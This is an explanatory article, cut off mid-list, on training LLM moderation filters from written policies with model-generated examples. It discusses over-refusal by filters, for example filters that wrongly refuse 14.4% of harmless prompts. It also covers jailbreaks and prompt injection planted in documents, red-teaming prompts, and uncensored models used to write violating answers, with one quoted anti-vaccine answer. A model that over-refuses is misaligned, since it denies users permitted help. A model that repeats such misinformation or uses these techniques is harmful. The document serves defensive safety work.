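# Training Moderation Filters from Written Specifications Instead of Curated Safety Datasets

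## Moderation filters and where their training data comes from

A moderation filter is a classifier that checks whether text going into or coming out of a large language model breaks a rule. It is separate from the model it checks, and is usually a smaller language model trained to produce a label or a score instead of a reply. Developers also call it a guard, a guardrail or a safeguard. Training one requires many examples labelled as allowed or forbidden. The established source is a curated safety dataset, a collection of prompts or responses that people, models or both have labelled against a fixed list of harms. A newer method starts from a specification, which many papers call a policy, that states in ordinary language what the filter must flag and what it must let through. Language models then write and label the examples.

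### Before the model, after it, or both

An input filter classifies the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter classifies the answer. Each filter only returns a verdict, and the application decides whether to block the text, log it, send it to a human reviewer or let it pass.

Many deployments filter both inputs and outputs, because each filter misses things that the other can catch. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. An input filter would find nothing to flag in the question. A harmful request can also get a harmless reply, as when a model responds to a request for arson techniques by declining or by explaining how investigators examine a fire. Models that work with web pages and documents also take in text that the user didn't write,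 and an attacker can plant instructions in it.

Checking the output is hard to time because chat products show an answer as the model produces it. A filter that waits for the end may flag the harmful part after the user has read it. Holding back the whole answer avoids this but makes every user wait. A streaming filter scores the answer as it grows and can stop it midway, but it has to classify incomplete text. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which might lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

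Developers also train safety rules into the main model, but *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for adding a filter. Models with safety training still produce forbidden output under jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to get around that training. Retraining a model for every new rule is expensive and doesn't guarantee compliance, and a company that rents someone else's proprietary model often can't retrain it. Astroware AI, the company behind both HaloGuard filters, adds in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) that the owner of a separate filter can update, recalibrate and monitor it without changing the assistant.

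### Counting the errors

A filter can miss a violation (a false negative) or flag something that the rule permits (a false positive). Recall is the share of violations that the filter catches, and the false negative rate is the share it misses, so 90% recall means a false negative rate of 10%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and it is low if either one is low.

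Most filters give each item a score and flag the items that score above a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent text. AUC measures how well the scores separate violations from permitted items, and it does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. A related measure, AUPRC, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

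Some filters grade text on a scale, such as 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance). The usual measure of their accuracy is mean absolute error, the average distance between the filter's score and the human score. If people score three answers 2, 5 and 4 and the filter scores them 3, 5 and 2, the distances are 1, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 1.

Precision and F1 depend on how common violations are in the test set. For example, a filter with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate might be run on two sets of 10,000 messages. Violations make up half of the first set, as in many benchmarks, but only 1% of the second.

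| | Balanced test | 1% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5,000 | 100 |
| Violations caught (90%) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Permitted messages | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Permitted messages wrongly flagged (4%) | 200 | 396 |
| Precision | 95.7% | 18.5% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The filter is the same in both columns. In the second, more than four in five flags fall on innocent messages because innocent messages make up so much of the traffic. If violations are a share b of traffic, a filter with recall R and false positive rate F has precision bR / (bR + (1 − b)F). At a 1% base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 4% to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be right. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is not a useful measure here because it is 95.9% for this filter and 99% for a filter that never flags anything.

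One per cent is a reasonable guess at real conditions. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the moderation system OpenAI built for its own traffic. In a random sample of that traffic, 3.4% of items carried any undesired label. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. At that rate, the filter in the table would have a precision below 1% if it looked for self-harm alone.

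The error rates are realistic too. Astroware reports that the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model averages a false negative rate of 9.5%, a false positive rate of 4.3% and an F1 of 90.9% across seven benchmarks. The false positive rate in use may well be lower, because benchmarks often include innocent prompts that sound dangerous, while most ordinary traffic isn't borderline. The 18.5% illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast for any particular product.

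### The curated route: OpenAI's moderation system

Rarity also makes training data hard to find. If one prompt in 2,500 concerns self-harm, a team that labels random prompts will have to read about 2,500 of them to find each example. Most of OpenAI's system is designed to deal with this scarcity and with disagreements about labels.

Markov and colleagues began with a taxonomy, a list of the categories that the system should detect. They chose sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and divided several of these by severity. The finished model predicts eight labels: those five, plus sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The taxonomy also describes related content that is allowed, such as sex education, or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it.

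When the instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels gave the model conflicting examples. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions on cases where outside annotators and internal auditors disagreed, and added examples and sharper definitions to the instructions. To check the labels in each category, the auditors drew ten items that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%, and computed F1 on those. They didn't use the overall agreement rate because nearly all content is harmless, so the rate is high even when annotators and auditors disagree on the hard cases. The team also periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. People then reviewed a sample of the items where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, they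 relabelled the whole batch.

The team used active learning to find rare violations, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. They picked some items from production traffic at random, some because the model gave them a high score, and some because the score was close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a test of the method, Markov and colleagues started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 production samples and picked about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the items picked this way had an undesired label, and 1.85% involved self-harm, compared with 0.09% under random sampling.

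The same work gives some indication of how useful real traffic is for training. The figures below are AUPRC on a validation set from OpenAI's production traffic, for models trained on progressively larger mixtures.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled production samples | 0.843 | 0.621 |

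Synthetic examples helped with hate, where the team had designed many of them to correct a specific fault (an early model treated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful). They helped little with self-harm, where real messages helped a great deal. In another trial, performance fell when the team added twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and took their labels from the prompts without checking the output. These results may not apply to every method that relies on generated data, because the synthetic examples were template sentences and the output of GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, and the team was adding the unchecked examples to a large, clean dataset that it already had.

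Curating a safety dataset is slow and requires human labour. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced the public version of the system in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. They called building and maintaining one's own classifiers "an extensive process" and offered OpenAI's as a free alternative. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), who had run safety teams at OpenAI and Meta, write in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that large labelling teams are complicated to set up and slow to redirect when rules change. They also point to the harm to moderators' mental health. Curation also requires traffic to label, which a product that has not launched does not have.

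Even when a developer can afford labels, those labels reflect one definition of harm, and a developer who uses a public dataset adopts its definitions. An annotator following OpenAI's taxonomy would mark "I will kill you" as violence, but a site for fiction writers might not want it flagged. Markov and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared OpenAI's model with Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. OpenAI's model did better on test data that followed OpenAI's taxonomy. Perspective did better on Jigsaw's own data in most categories, including insults (0.88 against 0.85), although OpenAI had trained on half of Jigsaw's training set. Some of the categories matched only roughly, so the margins mean little, but the pattern is what one would expect if each model had learned its maker's definitions.

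### Three ways to enforce a new rule

Suppose a company wants to enforce this rule on its customer-service assistant: "Never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees." No general list of harms covers this rule. The example comes from *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a paper from the company Plurai on training filters for custom rules.

The company could collect and label examples, but it will not find many. The public benchmark from which Mazza and Levi took the rule had 22 relevant dialogues, and they needed more human annotation to reach 112, which was only enough for a test set. If the company does build a proper training set, it can expect an accurate filter that runs quickly and cheaply. It will usually have to retrain the filter when the rule changes, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes of classifiers in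 general.

The company could instead give the rule to a capable model along with each message and ask for a verdict. Such a policy-conditioned model needs no training data from the company. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight model for this use and stresses that developers can revise the policy as they go, because it isn't trained into the model. However, the model must process the rule with every message at run time and has to be large enough to interpret rules it hasn't seen before. It may also be less accurate. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

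The company could instead have language models generate examples of assistants keeping and breaking the rule, label those examples, and train a small filter on them. This is a specification-trained filter. Fatehkia and colleagues compare the process to compilation because large models interpret the written rule once, in advance, and the finished filter runs without it. By their own measurements, their filter is 5 to 100 times faster than policy-conditioned models. Changing the rule requires generating new data and retraining, so the approach suits rules that stay the same for a while, and Fatehkia and colleagues assume that most deployment policies do.

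The weak point of this third route is the quality of the generated examples. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples will produce text that reflects its own safety training rather than the policy in question. Many of these examples are harmless, and a model trained on them refuses too much. According to *Fence* (2026), synthetic data is also hard to match to real use in meaning and distribution, a gap that OpenAI's production samples closed in the table above. Part of the annotation work therefore becomes the work of designing a generation process and checking its output.

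In practice, developers mix generated and curated data. OpenAI's curated system included synthetic data from the start. The general safety filter in *PAM* is trained on about 90,000 examples built from a specification and 50,000 from public safety datasets, so its scores on safety benchmarks don't isolate the effect of the generated data. To avoid this mixing, Mazza and Levi give their method only a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples.

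### From Constitutional AI to specification-trained filters

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, popularised the idea that a short text could replace thousands of harm labels. Earlier methods relied on tens of thousands of human judgements about which of two answers was better. Bai and colleagues instead used about ten written principles. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using those principles, then trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and they used its choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. One stated aim was to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed. The preference model is quite similar in form to a specification-trained filter, but it was used to supply the reward for training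 the assistant, not to check messages in a running product.

The following year, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) applied written rules to content moderation itself. Policy experts write a rule and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the text of the rule, without seeing the experts' labels. Where the two disagree, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the wording and revise the rule, then repeat the process. OpenAI claimed that this cut the cycle for a policy change from months to hours. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. OpenAI also briefly mentioned that, for large volumes, GPT-4's labels could be used to fine-tune a much smaller model. This provides the labelling half of the third route,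 but the messages to be labelled still had to come from another source.

The smaller model was attractive because it cost less. In January 2024 Willner and Chakrabarti judged general-purpose models too expensive and too slow to read a policy for every real-time decision, and hoped for a new generation of cheap models that specialised in interpreting policies. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard fit that description fairly closely, though the speed figures in *PAM* suggest that cost and delay remain problems.

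Other developers used the policy to train the filter instead of having the filter read it at run time. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training data for input and output filters from a constitution, a specification that lists both permitted and restricted content. In May 2025 Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar published the first version of their pipeline as SGM, which they later revised and renamed PAM. The pipeline extended the idea beyond safety, to rules such as respect for vegan diets and limits on medical advice. *BARRED* followed in April 2026 and the first HaloGuard in July.

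The specifications have grown. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used about ten principles, which they admitted were chosen in a "fairly ad hoc" way. The constitution behind *HaloGuard 1.0* has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and Astroware organised about 1.26 million training and test prompts around it.

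## Writing the specification

A specification can be one sentence or several thousand entries. Language models can generate training data from either, but they have to fill in whatever the specification leaves out.

### SGM's seventeen short rules

For SGM, Fatehkia and colleagues wrote 17 specifications of one or two sentences each, meant to represent the rules a real deployment might need.

| Group | Rules | Subjects |
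|---|---|---|
| General safety | 3 | Harmful content; suitability for under-13s; suitability for ages 13 to 17 |
| Cultural and personal values | 11 | Islam and Christianity; allergens, halal and kosher food, vegetarian and vegan food; the values of six regions |
| Limits on professional guidance | 2 | Finance and law; medicine |
| Neutrality | 1 | Controversial topics |

The general safety rule is a single sentence: "Responses must not contain content that could enable or encourage harmful actions." It doesn't define harm, give examples, or include exceptions.

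The models that generate the data supply the missing detail. Another of the 17 rules requires answers about food to mention possible allergens, but the rule doesn't name any. GPT-4o expanded it into instructions for the models that write user questions. One instruction was to word the questions ambiguously, so that an assistant would have to infer the allergen. This led to the question "I'm craving something sweet and creamy. Any ideas?" Another was to place food in social settings, which led to questions about Korean barbecue and an Ethiopian Christmas feast.

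The models sometimes add more to a rule than its author meant. Qwen2.5-72B turned the neutrality rule, which requires balanced information on controversial topics, into eight instructions for writing violations. Most fit the rule, such as favouring one side in a political debate, but others included promoting a brand and encouraging discrimination or violence. A filter trained on the resulting examples may enforce a wider rule than the one in the specification. People can review the instructions before anyone uses them, as Fatehkia and colleagues suggest, but the reviewers need to know what the author meant the rule to cover.

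### An entry in HaloGuard's constitution

*HaloGuard 1.0* puts many of these choices in the text. Of its 46 files, 29 cover harmful topics and 17 cover ordinary ones such as programming and creative writing. The files divide into 490 categories, which divide further into the 2,940 subcategories.

The pipeline generates examples separately for each subcategory. The corpus holds about 430 records per subcategory on average, including translations and other variants. SGM's roughly 90,000 general safety examples, half of them Arabic translations, all come from one sentence, which doesn't specify how to divide them between topics such as weapons and fraud.

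Astroware prints part of its violence file in full. One of the subcategories under arson concerns accelerants, the substances that make a fire spread.

| Field | Contents for this entry |
|---|---|
| Prohibited behaviour | Choosing, obtaining or using flammable substances to make a fire bigger or harder to put out |
| Surface cues | "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern", "ignition point" |
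| Benign confusions | Analysing a fire investigation report; forensic detection of accelerants; lighting a campfire; teaching fire science |
| Coverage axes | Direct request, roleplay or hypothetical; overview, step-by-step or technical detail; prose, list or question and answer |

Surface cues are words that harmful and innocent messages share. Benign confusions are the innocent uses that a filter is most likely to flag by mistake. The pipeline uses both to write a harmless look-alike for each harmful example. A word like "accelerant" then appears in both safe and unsafe prompts, so the filter can't rely on the word alone.

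The coverage axes vary the form of a request but not its meaning. This entry has three axes with three options each, which makes 27 combinations. Without the axes, a model might keep writing the same direct question.

Two further fields apply to the whole file. One, which Astroware calls the harmless boundary, lists permitted content that resembles harmful content. In the violence file, this includes figurative language, such as a plan to "kill it in the market". The list has 15 subcategories, nearly as many as the 17 in the harmful list.

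The other is a risk tier, which affects how broad the permitted side is and what mix of data the pipeline produces. Violence is in the "high" tier, which allows almost no harmful requests but leaves room for legitimate ones. Chemical weapons are "critical", with a narrow permitted side. Drugs and fraud are "moderate" because people have many legitimate reasons to discuss them. Hate speech is "sensitive" because the verdict depends heavily on context and false positives are a serious risk.

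The finished filter returns only a verdict and a broad category. Astroware uses the subcategories internally to find which parts of the constitution the filter has learned badly and to generate more data for those parts.

### A format that lawyers can edit

Astroware wrote its constitution for its own filters, whereas IBM Research designed *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* so that other organisations could write and exchange policies. Each policy covers a group of related risks and is stored as YAML, a structured text format that people and programs can read. For each risk, the policy writer describes the requests it covers and fills in two lists in ordinary language, `reply_cannot_contain` and `reply_may_contain`. The pipeline uses the first list to generate questions that invite a violation and the second to guide acceptable replies.

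Other fields cover the application's runtime behavior. The author can choose a reply type, such as an explicit refusal, a polite redirection, a partial answer or a transfer to a human agent. An exception code lets the application log a violation or handle it in its own way. The format also records versions, which IBM needed when auditors certified the development of its Granite models under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems.

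IBM illustrates the format with a travel assistant that gets questions about alcohol. In a country where adults may drink, the policy on minors and beer forbids advice on getting around age checks but allows information about the legal drinking age. In a country that prohibits alcohol, the policy forbids any information about alcoholic drinks but allows the assistant to suggest alternatives. A reply that states the drinking age would comply with the first policy and probably violate the second.

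IBM also tested the format with people who work in AI safety and regulation. Five participants, including legal experts and AI scientists, revised draft policies for 102 risks from existing benchmarks and risk lists. Much of the work was removing duplicates and regrouping related risks, which reduced the set to 80. A sixth participant, with real authority in the organisation, then approved or rejected the results. In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy from scratch and copied the YAML into Word to track changes. Both groups largely ignored the runtime fields. These small trials suggest that lawyers can write in this format, but they didn't measure whether the policies lead to more accurate filters.

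### A pork rule in two versions

Fatehkia and colleagues use a hypothetical ban on pork to explain why general-purpose models can be poor judges of custom rules. They write that a model given this ban and a lasagna recipe that contains pork will often score the recipe highly because pork is normal in lasagna. The closest of the 17 actual rules requires answers to respect halal and kosher guidelines "where relevant".

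Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant for Muslim and Jewish households and starts with one sentence: "Responses must not recommend pork." A fuller version might look like this (it is an illustration, not a published policy):

- The rule applies to recipes, meal plans, shopping lists and restaurant suggestions.
- Flag any answer that suggests cooking or eating pork, including bacon, ham and lard, even as one option among several.
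- Flag a recipe with an ingredient that often comes from pigs, such as gelatine or sausage, unless the answer specifies a pork-free version.
- Let through an answer that warns the user about pork in a dish or replaces it with something else.
- Let through facts about pork in history, religion, farming or nutrition, as long as the answer doesn't include a pork recipe.
- Flag a pork recipe even if the user wants it for someone with no dietary restrictions. Let through a factual answer about what that person eats.

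Hidden ingredients need their own line in the specification. A marshmallow recipe, for example, may list gelatine, which usually comes from pigs, without mentioning pork. Under the one-sentence rule, one judge model might associate gelatine with pork and flag the recipe, while another passes it. The longer version gives both judges the same instruction. It also makes the generating models more likely to write marshmallow recipes.

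Even the short rule should allow an answer about why navies once carried salt pork, because the answer doesn't recommend anything. But if "pork" appears in the training data mostly in violations, the filter may learn to flag the word. The exception for history is useful mainly because it adds permitted answers about pork to the data.

A model can't work out from general knowledge how the filter should treat a user who asks about someone else's diet. Suppose a user wants to make pulled pork for a neighbour who isn't religious. The filter could let the recipe through if the company only wants to stop its users from eating pork by accident, but should flag it if the company doesn't want its product to provide pork recipes at all. The fuller version above takes the stricter view, but either is reasonable. The company has to choose, because otherwise the judge models will decide example by example,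 perhaps inconsistently.

A more detailed rule can still miss cases its author cares about. Both versions allow a beef lasagna with cheese because it contains no pork, but kosher law forbids mixing meat and dairy. The vaguer SGM rule about halal and kosher guidelines would cover this case if the models can apply the dietary laws.

### Vagueness and conflict

Dietary rules are fairly easy to spell out, but several of SGM's other rules depend on broad terms such as "Western cultural values". The neutrality rule, for example, doesn't define "controversial" or "balanced". Fatehkia and colleagues print an answer to a question about whether vaccines cause autism. The answer firmly rejects the link and received the top score of 5. Few scientists would object to that score, but a judge that took "balanced" to mean presenting both sides could have marked the answer down.

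A company's existing policy may not be much more precise. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the moderation policies of 14 online generative AI tools and found that the policies were comprehensive but usually gave few details of practical implementation. A company that pasted a policy like that into a data pipeline would leave a lot of interpretation to the models.

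*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts remedies for this problem from American law. One is to refine a vague rule before applying it, as administrative procedures clarify vague statutes. OpenAI similarly revised policies where its experts disagreed with GPT-4. Another is to constrain how a model interprets the rule, as legal doctrines constrain judges. The paper doesn't aim to remove all ambiguity, since some of it reflects legitimate trade-offs. When a filter is trained from a specification, though, most of the interpretation happens while models write and label the examples, and the filter learns those interpretations in training.

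Two rules in the same specification can conflict. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) wrote a policy to stop programmers from sending passwords and confidential data to coding assistants. One line blocks test credentials that follow a real format, and another allows values that are obviously synthetic. Both lines apply to a clearly labelled test key in a real format. In the final test, five of the 17 false positives were realistic but clearly labelled test data. Another seven were discussions of procedures, such as how to rotate API keys, that contained no secret. A list of harmless cases that are easily mistaken for violations, like HaloGuard's, would probably have included these discussions.

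Rules can also conflict. SGM's pipeline generated a question about must-try foods at a German Oktoberfest. A good answer would probably name pork knuckle and several sausages, so it might score well on a rule about Western cultural values and badly on a pork ban. Fatehkia and colleagues deal with this by training the filter to return a separate score for each rule. The judges also score one rule at a time, so an example doesn't need a single label that satisfies both rules. The company still has to set weights or thresholds, or decide which rule takes priority.

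Separate scores don't help if the rules produce poor examples. Fatehkia and colleagues warn that models may follow instructions less faithfully when a specification is very abstract, nuanced or conflicting, and suggest validating such specifications or having people review them. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* includes a program that does part of this checking. It finds policies on the same topic and reports where one allows content that another forbids, or where they call for different types of reply to similar requests. Its developers recommend that domain experts check the results.

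### Whether longer specifications give better filters

No published experiment appears to have trained the same filter on short and long versions of one specification and compared the results. The closest evidence comes from policy-conditioned models, where researchers can change the policy text and rerun the same test.

Park and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with four texts on 927 synthetic prompts. The second column of the table gives the number of sensitive prompts that the model blocked or sent for review.

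| Text given to the model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy, about 1,200 tokens | 96.5% | 3.0% | 96.8% |
| The same content as JSON | 92.7% | 1.3% | 90.7% |
| One-line instruction | 60.1% | 1.6% | 64.6% |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 59.2% | 13.8% | 61.4% |

Length alone didn't help, since the irrelevant text did no better than the single line. But the single line was only an instruction to choose between allow, block and review, with no explanation of what counted as sensitive. The experiment therefore compares a policy with no policy, and doesn't show how a one-sentence rule like SGM's would have done.

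The advantage over JSON, a structured data format, is also less certain than the accuracy column suggests. The test set had 368 sensitive prompts and 559 harmless ones, so the first two figures in the JSON row imply an accuracy of about 96%, not the reported 90.7%. The reported figure may be lower because it counts some "review" verdicts as errors.

Park and colleagues improved their policy by adding lines that dealt with particular cases. After looking at its mistakes on a validation set, they added ten lines in about 15 minutes. The most useful addition was a rule about Korean confidentiality markers, which the model had not handled reliably without it. When they removed the definition of prompt injection from the finished policy, the share of sensitive prompts that the model stopped fell by 46.8 percentage points.

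Smaller experiments had similar results. In *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (2026), adding definitions of four categories to the prompt raised accuracy from 44.0% to 53.1% for a Llama model and from 54.8% to 59.8% for GPT-OSS. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that breaks a policy into logical conditions. The filter had lower error rates with a 16-condition policy than with simpler ones, but a 24-condition version did no better. With either version, the filter wrongly refused 14.4% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.5% of unsafe ones.

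Extra lines in a specification affect the filter trained from it only if they change the examples or the labels. SGM provides weak evidence that they change the labels. Qwen2.5-72B was one of three models that labelled SGM's data, and it had a detailed rubric for that task. When Fatehkia and colleagues later gave it only the short rule and a generic five-point scale, its scores differed from the agreed labels by 0.72 points on average. The missing rubric probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the later prompt also left out the user's question and the agreed labels average in two other models' scores.

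Short specifications can still work well. With single-sentence safety rules, the better SGM filter reached an average F1 of 0.81 on four public safety benchmarks, compared with 0.84 for the best filter in the comparison. However, general safety is a favourable case because the generating models have already learned a lot about what people consider harmful, so they can fill in the details of a short rule roughly as the benchmark creators would. They have no such background for one company's policy on a specific topic, such as pork recipes for the neighbours.

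*HaloGuard 1.0* makes the strongest case for detail. Astroware argues that a broad instruction keeps producing the same few typical examples, and that a harmful category must be narrow before anyone can say what its harmless look-alike would be. Astroware also acknowledges that detail may leave some subcategories with too few examples, make the boundaries between them inconsistent, and make labels noisier. To address these problems, it sets a target number of examples for each subcategory, uses the lists of benign confusions to fix the boundaries, and has a judge model check the labels. HaloGuard's benchmark scores can't show how much the detailed constitution contributes, because its data also differs from that of rival filters in size, language coverage and use of paired examples.

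## Generating prompts and responses from the specification

A filter that judges answers learns from pairs of a user's question and an assistant's answer, so training one from a written rule requires generating thousands of these pairs. Fatehkia and colleagues divide the process into numbered tasks. T1 is the written rule, T2 to T5 produce the questions and answers, and T6 and T7 score the answers and train the filter.

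| Task | Input | Output | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | One rule | About 17 instructions for writing user questions | GPT-4o |
| T3 | One of those instructions | A list of ten or more questions | Eight open-weight models |
| T4 | A question and the instruction behind it | The same question or a repaired version | Qwen2.5-72B |
| T5 | A question | Answers that keep the rule and answers that break it | Four ordinary chat models and four that rarely refuse |

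The prompts, questions and answers below illustrate what each task would produce for the earlier rule, "Responses must not recommend pork". They are not SGM data.

### Instructions for writing questions

T2 produces system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Each one instructs a model to write user questions of a particular kind. Writing these system prompts by hand for every rule would take too long, so Fatehkia and colleagues wrote two meta-prompts, which are prompts that instruct a model to write other prompts.

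The direct meta-prompt produces system prompts that quote the rule. It instructs GPT-4o to cover plain requests, edge cases and deliberate attacks, and to imagine users ranging from naive to expert. For the pork rule, GPT-4o might write: "Generate questions from a user who insists on a particular meat, to test whether the assistant keeps to the rule against recommending pork." A model given this prompt would write questions such as "I only like bacon on my burgers, so which kind should I buy?"

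The indirect meta-prompt produces system prompts that don't mention the rule. It describes the task as red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. GPT-4o first lists topics related to the rule, then writes a system prompt for each topic and adds sample questions. For a rule about pork, the topics might include street food, Sunday roasts and hotel breakfasts, and one system prompt might be "Generate questions about traditional breakfasts in different countries." A question about how to make a full English breakfast doesn't mention pork, but the usual answer includes bacon and sausages.

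A pork filter would need both kinds. Most users of a cooking assistant won't know about the rule, so many violations will come from ordinary questions like the one about breakfast. If every question in the training data named pork, the filter would be trained on few answers that introduce it unprompted.

The two meta-prompts together produce an average of 17 system prompts per rule. A person then checks that these prompts fit the rule's intent and cover a wide range of users.

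### Writing and repairing the questions

In T3, eight models receive each system prompt, and each model writes a list of at least ten questions. Four are ordinary chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large). The other four, three Dolphin models and WizardLM-33B-Uncensored, are "uncensored" models, which answer requests that ordinary models refuse. From the breakfast prompt, one model might write "How do I make a full English breakfast?" and another "What should I cook for a typical breakfast in [country]?"

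The second question needs repair because no real user would type "[country]". In T4, Qwen2.5-72B checks whether each question makes sense on its own, is free of placeholder text and is in English. If a question fails, the model rewrites it, perhaps replacing "[country]" with "Germany". Its instructions are to ignore safety and preserve the question's intent, even if the result is harmful. Without these instructions, an ordinary model might soften the questions that are most useful for training.

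About 2% of the questions changed at this stage. For example, "How does [religion] view [topic]?" became a question about Christianity and abortion, and a vague question about "these symptoms" now specified headaches, fatigue and dizziness.

None of the three checks tests for duplicates or for whether a question fits the instruction used to generate it. Both faults appear in the sample of seven questions that Fatehkia and colleagues print for the instruction to write ambiguous questions about allergens. One question, about a potluck salad, appears twice, and another asks outright for a recipe with peanut butter.

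### Answers that keep and break the rule

T5 starts with another pair of meta-prompts, and this time Qwen2.5-72B writes the system prompts. For compliant answers, it lists situations where a user might push an assistant to break the rule, then condenses them into a short guideline. The pork guideline might be "Suggest dishes without pork, and offer a replacement when a traditional recipe uses it." For violating answers, it lists ways of breaking the rule and turns each one into an instruction, such as "Recommend bacon as a garnish" or "Describe pork as the only authentic choice."

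The four ordinary chat models then answer each question under the compliant prompt, and the four uncensored models answer it under the violating one. If the question is how to make a full English breakfast, an ordinary model might suggest beef sausages, eggs, mushrooms and beans, while an uncensored model might suggest pork sausages, back bacon and black pudding.

SGM's full dataset has 27,027 prompts and 216,062 responses, just 154 fewer than if each of the eight models had answered every prompt once. The number of prompts also fits the description of the earlier tasks. If each of the 17 rules has 17 system prompts, and eight models each write a list of questions for every system prompt, there are 2,312 lists, averaging just under 12 questions.

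Some of the violations are extreme. One uncensored model answered the question about vaccines and autism by claiming "overwhelming evidence" for the link, calling experts puppets of the drug industry and recommending natural remedies. A filter would probably learn to catch an answer like that from fairly few examples, but it would be harder to catch one that sounds balanced while leaving out the evidence on one side.

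Because compliant answers come from one group of models and most violations from another, a filter could partly learn to recognise a Dolphin model's style instead of the violation. The three Dolphin models are versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models closely related to those that write the compliant answers, which should narrow the difference in style. A test set from the same pipeline can't rule out that the filter relies on style, though, because its answers are divided between the models in the same way.

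Every example in SGM is a single question with a single answer. The filter classifies each turn separately, so it can't detect a violation that builds up over a conversation. If a user mentions in one message that their family keeps kosher and asks for a lasagna recipe in the next, the filter receives only the second message and its answer.

### Generator refusals

Uncensored models are necessary because ordinary ones are poor sources of violations. Developers train ordinary models not to write harmful text, so a model asked for instructions on making a weapon will usually refuse. The refusal complies with the safety rule, so the pipeline gets a compliant example instead of the violation it needed. Some models answer in part and add warnings, which gives a mild violation at most. The resulting gaps in the dataset are likely to be largest for the most dangerous content, where a safety filter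 most needs examples.

Uncensored models don't always break the rule either. *PAM* reports average scores on the 1-to-5 compliance scale for answers to prompts that told the model to break a rule. The Dolphin models averaged between 1.95 and 2.75, depending on the rule, and WizardLM averaged 3.5, on the compliant side of the midpoint. Fatehkia and colleagues consider this spread useful because a filter that predicts graded scores needs examples of moderate violations as well as severe ones. The spread also makes the instruction to break a rule an unreliable label, so judge models score every answer afterwards.

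Refusals can interfere with translation too. Few uncensored models write Arabic well, so Fatehkia and colleagues generated all their data in English and had Qwen2.5-72B translate it. When the model refused to translate a passage, they used Google Translate.

The pork rule is different because an ordinary chat model doesn't avoid suggesting bacon by default. Given the breakfast question and no special instructions, it would probably break the rule by accident. Such an answer may be better training data than one from a model told to promote pork, because it resembles the mistakes a deployed assistant would make. SGM doesn't collect such answers, since its ordinary models respond only under the compliant prompt. Adding them would take little extra work for rules about diet or allergens.

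### When the generator follows its own idea of harm

*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* warns against simply requesting "unsafe" examples, because a generator can comply and still produce the wrong data. For example, a model asked for unsafe cooking questions might write about undercooked chicken or poisonous mushrooms, neither of which would be useful for training a filter meant to flag pork.

IBM's pipeline therefore puts the policy into the generation prompt and also uses it to check the output. It works in five stages:

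1. A template combines the policy's list of forbidden content with a few example questions, called seeds, and a model writes new questions that invite a violation.
2. A program compares the wording of each new question with the seeds and with the other new questions, and removes close copies.
3. Granite Guardian, IBM's own moderation model, classifies each question against the policy, and the pipeline keeps only the ones that it classifies as unsafe.
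4. A model writes a reply to each remaining question, guided by the policy's list of permitted content.
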